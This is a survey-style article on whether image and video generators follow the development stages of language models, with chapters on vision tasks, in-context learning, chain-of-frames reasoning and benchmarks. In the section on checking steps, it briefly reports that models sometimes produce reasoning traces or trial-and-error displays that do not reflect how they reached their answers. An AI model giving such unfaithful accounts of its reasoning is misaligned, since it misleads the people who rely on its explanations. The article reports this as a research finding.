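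Language and image components are also becoming harder to separate. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) describes a language model that reasons about prompts and rewrites them, and is trained together with the image network by rewarding good pictures. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) moves the rewriter's skill into the text encoder, leaving no separate step to turn off. Even an ordinary encoder can contain an answer that the generator fails to use. Chu and colleagues examined the numbers that the encoder in Qwen-Image-2.1 passes to the image network. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the first token of the right answer was among the ten most probable, yet the generator wrote none of the answers.

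### Video made with code or 3D software

In autumn 2026, people also began making videos with general language models that do not generate video directly. TMTPost's *Claude、GPT“跨界”做视频，Seedance们的护城河还牢吗？* describes how Claude Opus 5.5, released by Anthropic in September, writes code that defines shapes and their movements. A browser runs the code, and other software records the frames and combines them into a video. One user took an hour to make a three-minute film about the history of AI from about 7,400 lines of code, and a company made a product video for about $2.

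This method suits moving text, charts, explanatory animation and abstract 3D scenes. A user can also correct one shot by changing a few lines of code and leave the rest alone, whereas a video generator often has to produce the whole clip again, with unwanted changes elsewhere. But TMTPost reports that Opus 5.5 struggles with realistic people and complex natural physics, where video generators are strongest.

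Claude Fable 5.2 extended the method to more detailed 3D scenes in November. DoNews' *从Vibe Video到Vibe World，Claude、GPT与视频模型争当“造物主”？* describes a pelican riding a bicycle, which the model built in the 3D program Blender with about 4,800 lines of Python. The pelican's legs, the chain and the wheels moved together. In another project, Fable 5.2 wrote its own rendering program for a flock of about 40,000 birds. It also made a playable game level from one prompt in eight hours, at an estimated cost of $550. A browser could then run the level without calling the language model again, whereas a video model that generates a game's images in real time must keep computing for as long as someone plays.

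These examples come mostly from creators showing their successful work, so they show what is possible but not how often attempts succeed. Some involve an image generator. The most widely viewed Opus 5.5 film, a dystopian short, was made with access to Midjourney, so its look can't be credited to code alone.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender and editing software, and some users combine it with a video generator. In a test by Higgsfield AI, Astra built a scene from simple grey shapes in Blender and planned the movements of the characters and camera. The video generator Seedance 2.5 then turned this plan into a finished clip, in which the camera passed through several connected spaces while the people and surroundings stayed consistent. The clip's spatial consistency was partly due to Astra's planning.

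It makes sense to compare all these methods as ways of doing a job. A test could give each the same brief, budget and number of revisions, then ask viewers to judge the results without knowing how they were made. The outcome would help someone choose a tool, but a win for Opus 5.5 would be evidence of progress in programming and planning rather than in learned video generation.

An experimenter could isolate the visual part by giving the same Blender scene to Seedance and to Blender's own renderer. They could isolate the planning by having Seedance make one clip from Astra's scene and another from a written prompt. *ReVAgent* (2026) uses several language-model agents to make videos that explain mathematics, and its ablation suggests how much planning can matter. Across 20 tasks, removing the agent that solves the problem lowered the score for clarity of reasoning by 57.2%, and removing the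 reviewer lowered it by 46.8%.

### When components depend on each other

An ablation is harder to interpret when the value of one component depends on another. *CollabVR* (2026) adds two components to Veo 3.1: a planner that divides a task into steps and a verifier that checks the clips. Adding only the planner gave a lower score than a single unaided attempt. Yet removing the planner from the full system also lowered the score, by 0.023. The planner allowed the system to do tasks that did not fit in one clip, but its plans worked better when the verifier caught errors between steps, so there is no single figure for its contribution.

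Replacing one component of a system can make a comparison unfair if developers adapted that component to work with another. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a prompt rewriter trained partly on how well one image generator follows the rewritten prompts. Another generator might do worse with the same rewriter, even if it is equally good at generating images. A thorough comparison would test every rewriter with every generator.

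Removing a component also makes the system smaller. *Semantic Forcing* (2026) avoids this in one experiment by keeping the same video generator and swapping a planner that works with visual representations for a language model of the same size, seven billion weights, that writes its plans as text. On two of five measures, the version with written plans scored about 20 and 17 points below a version that kept the visual planner but had no prompt rewriter. In this system, a text model could not fully replace the visual planner.

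The most complete way to separate a generator from language is to build it without a language component. Chu and colleagues trained small models from scratch using only images as input and output, with questions and answers drawn as pixels. A model with 130 million weights solved 78.6% of new arithmetic word problems when it wrote its working over successive frames. Since a model can learn to solve written questions in pixels, commercial generators' failures on such questions come from how developers train them. But these were narrow, computer-generated problems, and the experiment does not show how much a large video model's other abilities depend on language.

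## Stages defined by how a model is given a new task

The comparison with language models is most exact when stages are defined by how a model is given a task. A developer can train the model further on the task, as with GPT-1. A user can describe the task in words, as with GPT-2, or add worked examples to the prompt, as with GPT-3. Researchers have tried all three with image and video generators, mostly on computer vision tasks, which involve extracting information from a picture. These tasks include segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to an object), depth estimation (working out how far each point is from the camera) and surface normal estimation (working out which way each surface faces). A generator can produce the result as an image, for example by turning a dog white and everything else black.

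### Further training on vision tasks

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) created Vision Banana by continuing to train Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro on its original data, with a small share of vision tasks mixed in. The model answers with pictures that a program can convert into measurements. If the prompt asks for the skateboard in pure yellow (red 255, green 255, blue 0), the program finds the skateboard by collecting the pixels close to that colour.

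Depth needed a more elaborate code, because distances have no upper limit and colour values do. Gabeur and colleagues first squeezed each distance d, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1. With the settings they chose, their formula becomes:

f(d) = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

A point one metre away gets 0.17, one at ten metres gets 0.75 and one at a hundred metres gets 0.99, so nearby distances take up most of the range. Each number corresponds to a colour on a fixed path from black to white through the brightest colours. Every colour on the path stands for one distance, so the program can convert the finished picture back to metres.

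| Task | Vision Banana | Best comparable specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenting street scenes by category (overlap, higher is better) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Segmenting objects from indirect descriptions (overlap) | 79.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3) |
| Distance in metres (share of pixels within a factor of 1.25) | 92.9% | 91.8% (Depth Anything 3) |
| Surface direction (average error, lower is better) | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2) |

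Overlap is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. On the indirect descriptions, both systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help work out which object the user meant. Lotus-2 had trained on one of the four datasets behind the surface figures, but the other specialists in the table had not trained on data from these tests. A specialist that had trained on the street scenes scored 84.2 there, far above Vision Banana. The extra training did little harm to Vision Banana's ability to generate and edit images. People preferred its new images over those from Nano Banana Pro 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time.

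It is less clear which language-model milestone Vision Banana corresponds to. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare it to GPT-1 because the developers had to train the model further. Gabeur and colleagues compare it to instruction tuning because they think the extra data mainly taught the model to give answers in the right format. The comparison to instruction tuning fits better, because GPT-1 needed a separately fine-tuned copy for each task, whereas Vision Banana does all its tasks with one set of weights and the prompt selects the task. Marigold, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned in 2023 only to estimate depth, is a closer match for GPT-1.

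If Vision Banana is an instruction-tuned model, image generation reached the InstructGPT stage by April 2026, seven months before anyone reported the GPT-3 stage in off-the-shelf video models.

The result may also depend on an unusually good starting model. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) attempts the same with an open image editor, freezing the editor and training one small add-on for all tasks. The adapted editor did not match Google's model. Its depth maps had nearly the right shapes but the wrong absolute scale, and segmentation and depth competed for the add-on's capacity. A separate paper with the same title, by Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026), adapted open generators using only public datasets. Google has not released Vision Banana, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its lead comes from the base model and how much from the training data.

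### Tasks described in words

The main evidence on video models for the zero-shot stage is Wiedemer and colleagues' study of Veo 3. They gave the model a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. Of the 18,384 videos, the researchers judged 744 themselves, covering 62 tasks with twelve attempts each. The other 17,640 came from seven tasks that they measured more systematically, usually with both Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2.

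Veo 3's success varied widely across the 62 tasks. It sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve attempts and traced the edges in a picture in eleven, but it coloured a black-and-white photograph properly only once. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. One success in twelve is a low threshold, though GPT-2 became a milestone with similarly weak results.

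Most of the measured results use pass@10, the share of problems that at least one of ten attempts solves. For graded tasks, the researchers took the best score among the ten. They often also picked the best frame of each video. Someone using the model would not know which attempt or frame was best, so these figures measure what the model can produce, which may be well above its usual output.

On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1, while a specialised model scores 0.90. Veo 3 lost some of those points for drawing foliage and tyre treads that the human annotators had left out. On segmentation, it reached an overlap of 0.74 on 50 easy photographs with one to three large objects. The image editor Nano Banana scored 0.73, and the specialised model SAM 2 did better than both. Veo 3's score fell to 0.66 when the prompt specified a white background instead of a green one, perhaps because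 green screens are common in video.

In another test, the models had to line up the animals in a photograph against a white background, and a program counted them. Veo 3 got the number right in at least one of ten attempts for up to 93% of photographs. There were only between one and nine animals, though, so ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.

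Veo 3's largest reported gain over Veo 2 was on mazes, in which a red circle had to reach a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Nano Banana, which drew the whole route in a single edit, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones.

In the symmetry test, a pattern filled the left half of a grid, and the model had to mirror it on the right with every cell correct. Veo 3 did much better than Veo 2 and Nano Banana, but its results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Across ten wordings, its success rate on a single attempt ranged from 8% to 48% for recognisable shapes and from 4% to 68% for random patterns. A researcher who tried only the worst wording might have concluded that Veo 3 could hardly do the task, so Wiedemer and colleagues regard their scores as lower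 bounds on what the model can do.

The analogy test showed an object before and after a change, then a second object with an empty space beside it. The video model had to apply the same change to the second object. A language model judged which of three candidate pictures the result most resembled, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Veo 3 could copy changes of colour and size. Both Veo models scored below a third on reflections and rotations.

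A score below chance means that the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers confirmed this by taking a majority vote over ten attempts, which lowered the scores on reflections and rotations. Voting helps when errors are random, because random errors rarely match. But if a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer will nearly always win the vote. Veo 3 usually reflected or rotated the object, but along the wrong axis, while Veo 2 tended to copy it unchanged. Veo 3's mistake is closer to the right answer, but the scoring gives no credit for this.

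Wiedemer and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that video models might bring about a "GPT-3 moment for vision". All their evidence came from zero-shot use, which, fourteen months later, Hochlehnert and colleagues assigned to the GPT-2 stage. They wrote that image and video generation had not yet had its GPT-3 moment, because no one had shown that off-the-shelf models could learn from examples. Thaddäus Wiedemer, Been Kim and Robert Geirhos worked on both papers.

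In 2025 the phrase referred to general models replacing specialised ones, and in 2026 it referred to in-context learning, though Veo 3 itself had not changed. The later use matches OpenAI's papers more closely, since the GPT-3 paper is titled *Language models are few-shot learners*. By that standard, Veo 3's results put it at the GPT-2 stage, even though the study that reported them mentioned GPT-3.

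### What counts as zero-shot

Calling a result zero-shot implies that the model had not trained on the task, which is hard to check when companies keep their training data secret. Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, use a weaker definition, in which the tester gives the model only a written prompt and does not train or modify it. They compared 20 models, including image generators, specialist models and language models that read images, on 500 pictures from each of eleven public tests.

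One result shows why the definition matters. The open image editor Qwen-Edit-2511 estimated indoor depth with an average error of 5.6%, close to the 4.5% of the specialist Depth Anything V2 and less than half the 12.3% of Nano Banana Pro. But Qwen's developers say its training data included depth estimation, so its score is evidence of ordinary supervised learning. Google and OpenAI do not publish enough to rule out the same explanation for their models.

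To reduce this problem, Di and colleagues included manga and paintings. A generator was probably trained on many such pictures, but few with object outlines marked.

| Test | Best image generator | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation in manga (overlap) | 55.9 | 18.0 |
| Segmentation in paintings (overlap) | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Segmentation from indirect descriptions (overlap) | 70.3 | 62.5 |
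| Segmentation in ordinary photographs (overlap) | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Indoor depth, without Qwen-Edit (error, lower is better) | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Counting objects (average error, lower is better) | 7.3 | 16.7 |

The specialist that did best on ordinary photographs had trained on that test. The generators' advantage on manga, where specialists trained on photographs did badly, is the strongest evidence that they can segment pictures without being taught to. The specialists remained well ahead at estimating depth, which depends more on precise measurement than on recognising objects. They were also much faster, with Depth Anything V2 handling 828 images a minute and Qwen-Edit 1.5 on the same processor.

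Few generators had these abilities. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 produced no usable segmentation. BAGEL and several other models that combine language and image generation returned the original picture with something like a colour filter over it. Every generator failed at estimating surface normals, even when the result looked plausible. Only a few image generators, mainly the Nano Banana family, can be said to have reached the zero-shot stage.

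Di and colleagues also object that Gabeur and colleagues tuned only one generator and did not report how well it did before tuning. In their own tests, which partly fill this gap, Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on the indirect descriptions without tuning, against Vision Banana's 79.3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Vision Banana had Gemini's help and was scored on the whole test, but they suggest that the model could already do most of the segmentation before tuning. For surface normals, however, the untuned generators could not follow the colour code, in which red, green and blue stand for the three components of a direction, while Vision Banana matched the specialists after tuning. Examples may well help with a convention like this, which is hard to explain in words but easy to show.

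### Learning from examples

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested whether Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 do better when the prompt contains examples. They needed at least one task that the models could not have met in training, so they invented "chromatic scramble", which changes the colours of an image according to a fixed rule. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and the rule is:

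- new red = 255 − old blue
- new green = old green
- new blue = (old red + 128) mod 256

"Mod 256" means that values above 255 start again from zero. Take a grass-green pixel with red 60, green 160 and blue 40. Its new red is 255 − 40 = 215, its green stays at 160 and its new blue is 60 + 128 = 188, which makes a dusty pink. If the old red had been 200, the sum would have been 328 and the new blue 72.

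They measured error as a percentage of the error from leaving the picture unchanged. For the grass-green pixel, leaving it unchanged gives a squared error of 155² + 0² + 148² = 45,929. A model that got the red right but left the blue at 40 would have an error of 148² = 21,904, or about 48%. A score of 100% is no better than leaving the picture unchanged, and scores can exceed 100%.

The main experiment used 50 nature photographs, with zero to ten pairs of original and scrambled pictures as examples. The prompt always stated the rule in words, but without examples Omni 1.1's error was about 100%. One example reduced the error, and each doubling of the number of examples after that lowered it by another 5.9%, so going from one example to eight would cut it by about 17% (1 − 0.941³).

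Users can also give a video model examples in many arrangements, such as separate files, tiles in one picture or successive parts of one video. The benefit of examples does not depend on one particular prompt. With still images, a single example lowered the error in 31 of 32 arrangements, and four examples did better than one in 28. When the task used moving video, four did better than one in 20 of the 32.

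However, an example that showed only the scrambled picture helped almost as much as a pair, even though the model cannot see which colour turned into which without the original. Much of the benefit of the first example must therefore have come from showing what kind of result the user wanted, which is task recognition. The further gains from additional examples look more like task learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues note that such trends alone cannot establish this. Researchers could test it by pairing the originals with wrong answers. Min and colleagues did this with language models in *Rethinking the role of demonstrations* (2022) and found that random labels often did little harm, which suggested that those models had mainly been recognising the task. Nobody has yet reported this test for Omni or Seedance.

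They then tried four computer vision tasks. Examples substantially lowered both models' error on three of them and lowered it less on depth estimation.

| Task and model | Error without examples | Error with examples | Specialists' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction, Omni 1.1 | 55.3° | 47.0° (one example) | About 13° to 25° |
| Surface direction, Seedance 2.5 | 60.9° | 49.3° (five) | About 13° to 25° |
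| Locating body joints, Omni 1.1 | 62% | 49% (five) | Under 10% |
| Following objects through a video, Omni 1.1 | 83.2% | 61.8% (one) | 9% to 11% |
| Following objects through a video, Seedance 2.5 | 83.5% | 50.8% (one) | 9% to 11% |

The specialists' figures for surface direction and body joints come from other test sets, so those comparisons are rough. The surface errors in the table exclude mistakes caused only by using the wrong colour code. With those included, Omni's error without examples was 72.4°, of which about 17° came from using the wrong code. Examples after the first barely improved the underlying geometry for Omni but continued to improve it for Seedance.

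When the task was to follow objects through a video, the only example was the correct answer for that video's first frame, which showed the model which objects to mark and in which colours. Repeating that answer for every frame would have given an error of 77.3%, so both models did more than copy it.

Examples helped less on reasoning. On VBVR-Pro, a set of visual puzzles, Omni's error fell only slightly, and even with five examples the improvement was within the margin of error. On mazes, Omni needed five examples to show a statistically significant improvement over none. The clearest gain was on cellular automata, grids of blue and white cells that change step by step. Under one rule, every blue cell moves one place down and one to the right. The prompt stated the rule exactly, yet both models followed it better when given examples.

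On several reasoning tasks, the error fell at first and then rose as the number of examples grew. When the models had to predict which container a rolling ball would land in, they did best with two or three examples. One likely reason is that the models sometimes blended the layouts of different examples into the new scene. Another is that the examples in the ball and maze tasks shared one 720p frame with the question, so with five examples the question had only a sixth of the frame. The shared frame can't explain why Seedance got worse after one example on cellular automata, where each example was a separate file.

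The last experiment combined examples with repeated attempts. For each photograph in the scramble task, Omni made ten attempts, and the researchers selected the best by comparing each with the correct answer. More attempts lowered the error, and did so faster when the prompt contained more examples. The two methods were "superadditive", meaning that together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. This happened because examples improved the best attempts considerably but left the worst about as bad as before. Examples made a good result more likely without making the model dependable. A real user, who doesn't have the correct answer, would need some other way to find the good attempt.

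These results meet the definition of in-context learning that Hochlehnert and colleagues adopted, which requires only that information in the prompt lowers the error. The models can meet this definition even though they perform worse than the specialists. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that GPT-3 also did much worse than fine-tuned models on many tasks. The evidence is weakest for learning a new rule from examples alone, because the prompts for the scramble and the automata already contained the rule.

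### Is there a common path?

Hochlehnert and colleagues end by asking whether the abilities of generative models develop along a common path in every modality and, if so, which stage comes next for video. They leave the question open. An argument that the answer is yes would need four claims:

1. Language models went from fine-tuning to zero-shot use to in-context learning.
2. Image and video models gained the same abilities in the same order.
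3. The match is not simply a result of shared methods or of what researchers chose to test.
4. A sequence that has matched so far will continue to match.

The history of language models supports the first claim, although the stages overlap, since OpenAI already put examples in some of GPT-2's prompts.

With only these three stages, video models follow the same order as language models, but adding instruction tuning changes that. Language models learned from examples in 2020, and instruction tuning followed in 2021 and 2022. Image models were trained to follow instructions first. InstructPix2Pix, released in November 2022, was a version of Stable Diffusion trained to follow written editing instructions such as "turn him into a cyborg". Off-the-shelf generators that learn from examples came four years later. Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 could also edit videos on request before anyone tested them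 with examples, whereas GPT-3 had no training in following instructions.

Supporters of a common path could reasonably reply that instruction following was never a separate stage for image models, because they learn from captioned pictures and so take written requests from the start. But this means that language models have a stage that image models lack, so a forecaster could not predict video's future from the stages of language models alone.

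Even if image and video generation went through the same three stages in the same order as language models, that would be only modest evidence that the fields develop alike. Three events can happen in six orders, so two unrelated histories would match one time in six if every order were equally likely. The chance of a coincidence is higher than that because each stage is harder to reach than the one before. Fine-tuning can make a fairly weak model useful for one task. Zero-shot use needs a model that already has the skill, and learning from several examples also needs room for them in the prompt. Any technology that improved gradually would tend to reach the stages in this order.

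The dates are also uncertain, because a paper shows that an ability existed by a certain time, but the ability may be older. Seedance 2.5 came out in July 2026 and Omni 1.1 in August, months before the paper. Earlier models often couldn't be tested in the same way. Google's previous video models took in only the last second of existing footage, which left little room for a series of examples. A longer context may have created the ability or only made it possible to observe.

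There are signs that one-shot learning is older than the paper that announced it. Fourteen months earlier, in 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 an analogy test with a worked example in the picture and an instruction that did not say which change to make. To copy a change of colour or size, the system had to work it out from the example. This looks like one-shot learning, unless the language model that rewrites Veo's prompts identified the change. Bar and colleagues had already done something similar with specially trained models in *Visual prompting via image inpainting* (2022). They put an example and a new question in one picture and had a model fill a gap with the answer.

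A broader definition of in-context learning changes the date again. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave Wan 2.1, a small open model from 2025, the end of a video clip and measured which of three continuations was most likely under the model. All three showed the same event at the same moment, filmed from different positions. The continuation from the same camera as the clip was the most likely in 197 of 198 cases. They count this as in-context learning because the earlier frames reduced the model's error. But matching the camera angle of the previous frame is part of continuing any video. If this is enough, almost every competent video model has reached the GPT-3 stage, and the milestone doesn't distinguish between them. The narrower test, in which worked examples improve performance on a task, is more useful.

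The claim that video and language models developed independently is the hardest to defend. The same companies build both and use transformers for both, and Omni may owe much of its ability to learn from examples to its training on text. The effect appears in both Omni and Seedance, so it is not limited to one company's model, but both developers also had language models to draw on. Researchers also knew that in-context learning had followed zero-shot use in language models, so they looked for it in video.

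A video model trained without text would be a better test. If it could learn a new task from examples, a common cause, such as large-scale training on varied data, would become more plausible. If it could not, the similarity to language models would look more like a transfer from language.

There is already evidence against the final claim, that the sequence will continue. In 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues compared Veo 3 to a language model that had not yet had instruction tuning, and expected further training to improve it. Gabeur and colleagues soon showed with Vision Banana that such training works on an image generator. Wiedemer and colleagues had good reason to expect this, because the model already had much of the skill and needed to learn the format. Someone who relied only on the order of the milestones would have expected in-context learning to come first, and in November 2026 would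 have predicted instruction tuning as the next stage, seven months after Vision Banana.

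## Reasoning and physical understanding in generated video

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in writing before answering. A video model that moves a dot through a maze square by square also appears to work in steps. In their study of Veo 3, Wiedemer and colleagues used the term chain-of-frames, by analogy with chain-of-thought, for solving a visual problem step by step over the frames of a generated video. How far the analogy holds depends on what the steps are, whether anyone can check them, whether the model can correct them, and whether more computation leads to better answers.

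### What counts as a step

In a written chain of thought, the model finishes each step, a sentence or an equation, before starting the next, and every later word can draw on it. Most video diffusion models instead denoise all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. This differs from the description in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which each frame builds on the one before, as in a written chain of thought.

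Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the real steps are the denoising steps, and call this chain-of-steps. At each one, they calculated the finished video that the model was heading for:

x̂₀ = xₛ − σₛ·v

Here xₛ is the noisy video at step s, v is the model's estimate of the direction from finished video to pure noise, and σₛ is the amount of noise left. In the early steps of a maze video, x̂₀ showed several faint routes at once, and the wrong ones faded over later steps. In 72% of 200 examples, the researchers saw several candidate solutions, either side by side or overlaid.

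Overlapping candidates don't prove that the model is searching. Early in denoising, a diffusion model's prediction is an average of the videos compatible with its input, so if two routes both fit, it would show both as half-transparent even if the model never compared them. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are coherent solutions, and that they appear more often in a model trained on puzzles than in general video models.

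Their experiment with added noise is better evidence against a strict chain of frames. If each frame depended on the one before, wiping out a single frame at every denoising step should have broken the chain, but it lowered the score only a little. Wiping out all frames at a single denoising step cut the score from 0.685 to below 0.3. That result is less informative, because destroying everything the model has done so far would lower the score whatever the mechanism.

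Some newer models generate frames in order. *ViDecide* (2026) describes a video model that finishes each frame before starting the next and determines when to stop. It scored 77.9% on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots without crossing lines. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) argues against this design because a model that generates in order fixes the early frames too soon, while one that denoises the whole clip can still revise the beginning to fit the end. In *ViDecide*'s experiments, however, the frame-by-frame model beat the hierarchical method on every benchmark. The term "chain-of-frames" describes *ViDecide*'s model literally, but most commercial video generators only loosely.

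### Checking and correcting steps

Anyone can check a written step such as "12 − 5 = 7" on its own. For video, *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (Jun, Ding and colleagues, 2026) counts a solution as correct if every change from one frame to the next follows the rules and the video reaches the goal. In a maze, a program can find the first frame in which the dot crosses a wall, but few everyday scenes have rules that are so easy for a program to apply.

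Even when every frame is valid, the frames may not show how the model reached its answer. In one task from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), the model has to try pieces in a gap one at a time, cross out those that don't fit and stop at the right one. A trained model sometimes produced a convincing show of trial and error that did not reflect how it had chosen the piece. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes another test in which answers became more accurate while the frames leading to them stayed inconsistent. Language models, too, sometimes write chains of thought with reasons that played no part in their answers.

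Correcting a mistake is harder in video than in text. A language model can write "that was wrong" and try again, because its working is separate from its answer. In a video of a dot moving through a maze, the dot's path is both the working and the answer. If the dot crosses a wall, the video is wrong even if the dot then returns to the corridor. The model has to make any correction during denoising, where a viewer can't see it.

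The evidence on whether models revise early choices during denoising is mixed. Jun and colleagues found that their model fixed its route within the first few denoising steps and kept it to the end. Wang and colleagues found later corrections, including one in which the model first drew the wrong number of cubes and then corrected it. Training may explain part of the difference. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that chose the wrong colour in a sequence early on and never changed it. After reinforcement learning, the model again started with a wrong colour but switched towards the right one at the sixth of 30 steps. This single example shows only that such corrections are possible.

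### Whether more computation helps

Reasoning models such as o1 tend to solve more problems when they can write for longer. With video models, the benefit depends on where the extra computation goes. More denoising steps are often ineffective and can make the picture worse, according to *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (2026). More frames help up to a point. In *Thinking in Frames* (2026), a model trained on 81-frame videos did better on unfamiliar mazes when it generated 121 frames. At 141 frames it did worse than at 121, though still better than at 81. Extra frames also reduced visual detail in tangrams, puzzles in which flat pieces have to form a given shape.

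Another option is to make several videos and take the most common answer. Tong and colleagues raised Sora 2's accuracy on Arc Connect from 68% to 90% by doing this with five videos per puzzle. Voting works only if the errors differ from one video to the next, but *CollabVR* argues that reasoning errors are systematic.

Jun and colleagues' results support this. On hard mazes, a single attempt succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every attempt at every maze had that chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed on 98% of mazes (1 − 0.817²⁰). The actual figure was 60.0%, so the model must have failed some mazes repeatedly.

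They did better by restarting from the point of error. They first trained a small open model, Wan 2.2, to continue a video from an opening of any length. A rule-checking program then found the first bad frame, discarded everything from there on and had the model continue from the valid part. With the same limit of twenty attempts, this solved 81.0% of the hard mazes. On longer puzzles with keys and doors, unlike those in training, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 22.7%.

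The model needed the earlier motion as well as the current position. It could always repair a set of 40 maze videos when given the full opening, but it succeeded only 2.5% of the time when given just the last good frame. The video so far therefore functions partly like a written chain of thought, because it holds partial results that the model can build on. But a separate program has to find the video model's mistakes, whereas o1 can find some of its own.

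### Scores on reasoning tests

Guo and colleagues built an early test, MME-CoF, from 59 problems in twelve categories, including geometry, counting and medical images. Each model made six videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, but scored only 0.59 for following the instructions. An early version of Kling scored 0.01 on that criterion but had the highest score for visual stability, 2.43, so the average partly measures picture quality. Veo 3 could follow short, simple paths but usually failed at longer plans. In one manipulation task, it produced a new cucumber instead of handling the intended object.

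Tong and colleagues compared Sora 2 with language models that read images. On 1,050 puzzles about judging geometry by eye, such as finding which point a reflected ray passes through, Sora 2 was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29.7% for GPT-5. Sora 2 also solved 13.3% of the mazes, while the language models solved none. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025) reported success rates above 60% for leading models such as Sora 2. Its tasks also included Raven's matrices, which involve completing a pattern of shapes. The two papers tested the same model and appeared about a month apart, so a success rate means little without knowing how hard the puzzles were.

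*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* made scores more comparable by judging videos with programs instead of a language model. Its benchmark, VBVR, has 100 tasks with five problems each and gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. In the key-and-door task, collecting the key earns 35% of the marks, and then reaching the matching door earns another 25%. People scored 0.974, Sora 2 0.546 and Veo 3.1 0.480.

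Xu and colleagues released a harder version, VBVR-Pro, in August 2026. They judged that 47% of its 150 new tasks need several steps of reasoning, compared with 7% of the 150 kept from VBVR. They also tested language models as judges. When the models scored the same videos a second time, between 55% and 93% of their scores changed, though never by more than about 0.22. This is a reason for caution about small differences on MME-CoF.

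The table shows the leading results. The last column covers moving and rotating objects, on tasks that the specially trained models had not practised.

| Model | Output | All tasks | Moving and rotating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, trained on VBVR-Pro | Video | 0.670 | 0.763 |
| SenseNova-U1, trained on VBVR-Pro | Images and text | 0.638 | 0.451 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Images and text | 0.564 | 0.243 |
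| Seedream 5.0 Pro | Image | 0.557 | 0.223 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Images and text | 0.507 | 0.335 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Video | 0.499 | 0.588 |
| Kling 3.0 | Video | 0.392 | 0.455 |
| Veo 3.1 | Video | 0.309 | 0.242 |

Among models without special training, the best image generators beat the best video generator overall, which does not fit well with the idea that video models reason better because they have more frames. Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 had their clearest lead in moving and rotating objects. The comparison does not include Seedance 2.5 or Gemini Omni 1.1. Veo 3.1 scored 0.309, down from 0.480 on VBVR, because the tasks were harder and the scoring was different.

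Xu and colleagues report that even the best trained model performs well below humans, and training on more of the same puzzles may not close the gap. In the original VBVR study, Wan 2.2's score rose from 0.371 to 0.689 with 200,000 training videos, but was 0.685 with 500,000. A wider range of tasks seems to help more. Training on VBVR-Pro raised Wan 2.2's score on a separate test, V-ReasonBench, from 10.2 to 38.2, whereas training on the original VBVR raised it to only 18.1.

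Partial credit can also make models look more capable than they are. *ViDecide* used multi-step problems to test two models trained on these collections. The version of Wan 2.2 that scored 0.685 on VBVR solved only 11.3% of them, and a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning solved 7.7%.

In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) made problems that are easy to picture but hard to put into words. One was Rush Hour, in which the player moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park. They placed the cars at odd angles so that solvers couldn't treat the car park as a simple grid. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 never did better than random moves, even though the scoring overlooked small visual faults. Five people, all PhD students and two of them involved in the study, solved more than 60% of the hardest puzzles, so this figure indicates what able people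 can do rather than the average person. Each Veo video cost $3.20, more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5.

### Physical understanding

Physical accuracy was OpenAI's main reason for comparing Sora 2 with GPT-3.5. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test of this accuracy. A model receives the beginning of a real filmed experiment and generates what happens next. The experiments cover fluids, optics, solid objects, magnetism and heat. The researchers filmed each one twice to allow for natural variation between runs when comparing the generated video with the real one. The models of early 2025 did poorly overall but got some cases right, and how realistic a model's videos looked did not predict their physical accuracy. A later version, *Physics-IQ Verified*, appeared in June 2026.

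When a generated ball falls the wrong way, the model may lack the relevant physical information or may fail to use it. Researchers look for the information inside the model by probing. They run videos with known physics through the network and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Then they fit a simple formula, such as:

speed ≈ w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and the researchers choose w and b to fit one set of videos. If the formula also predicts the speed in new videos, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

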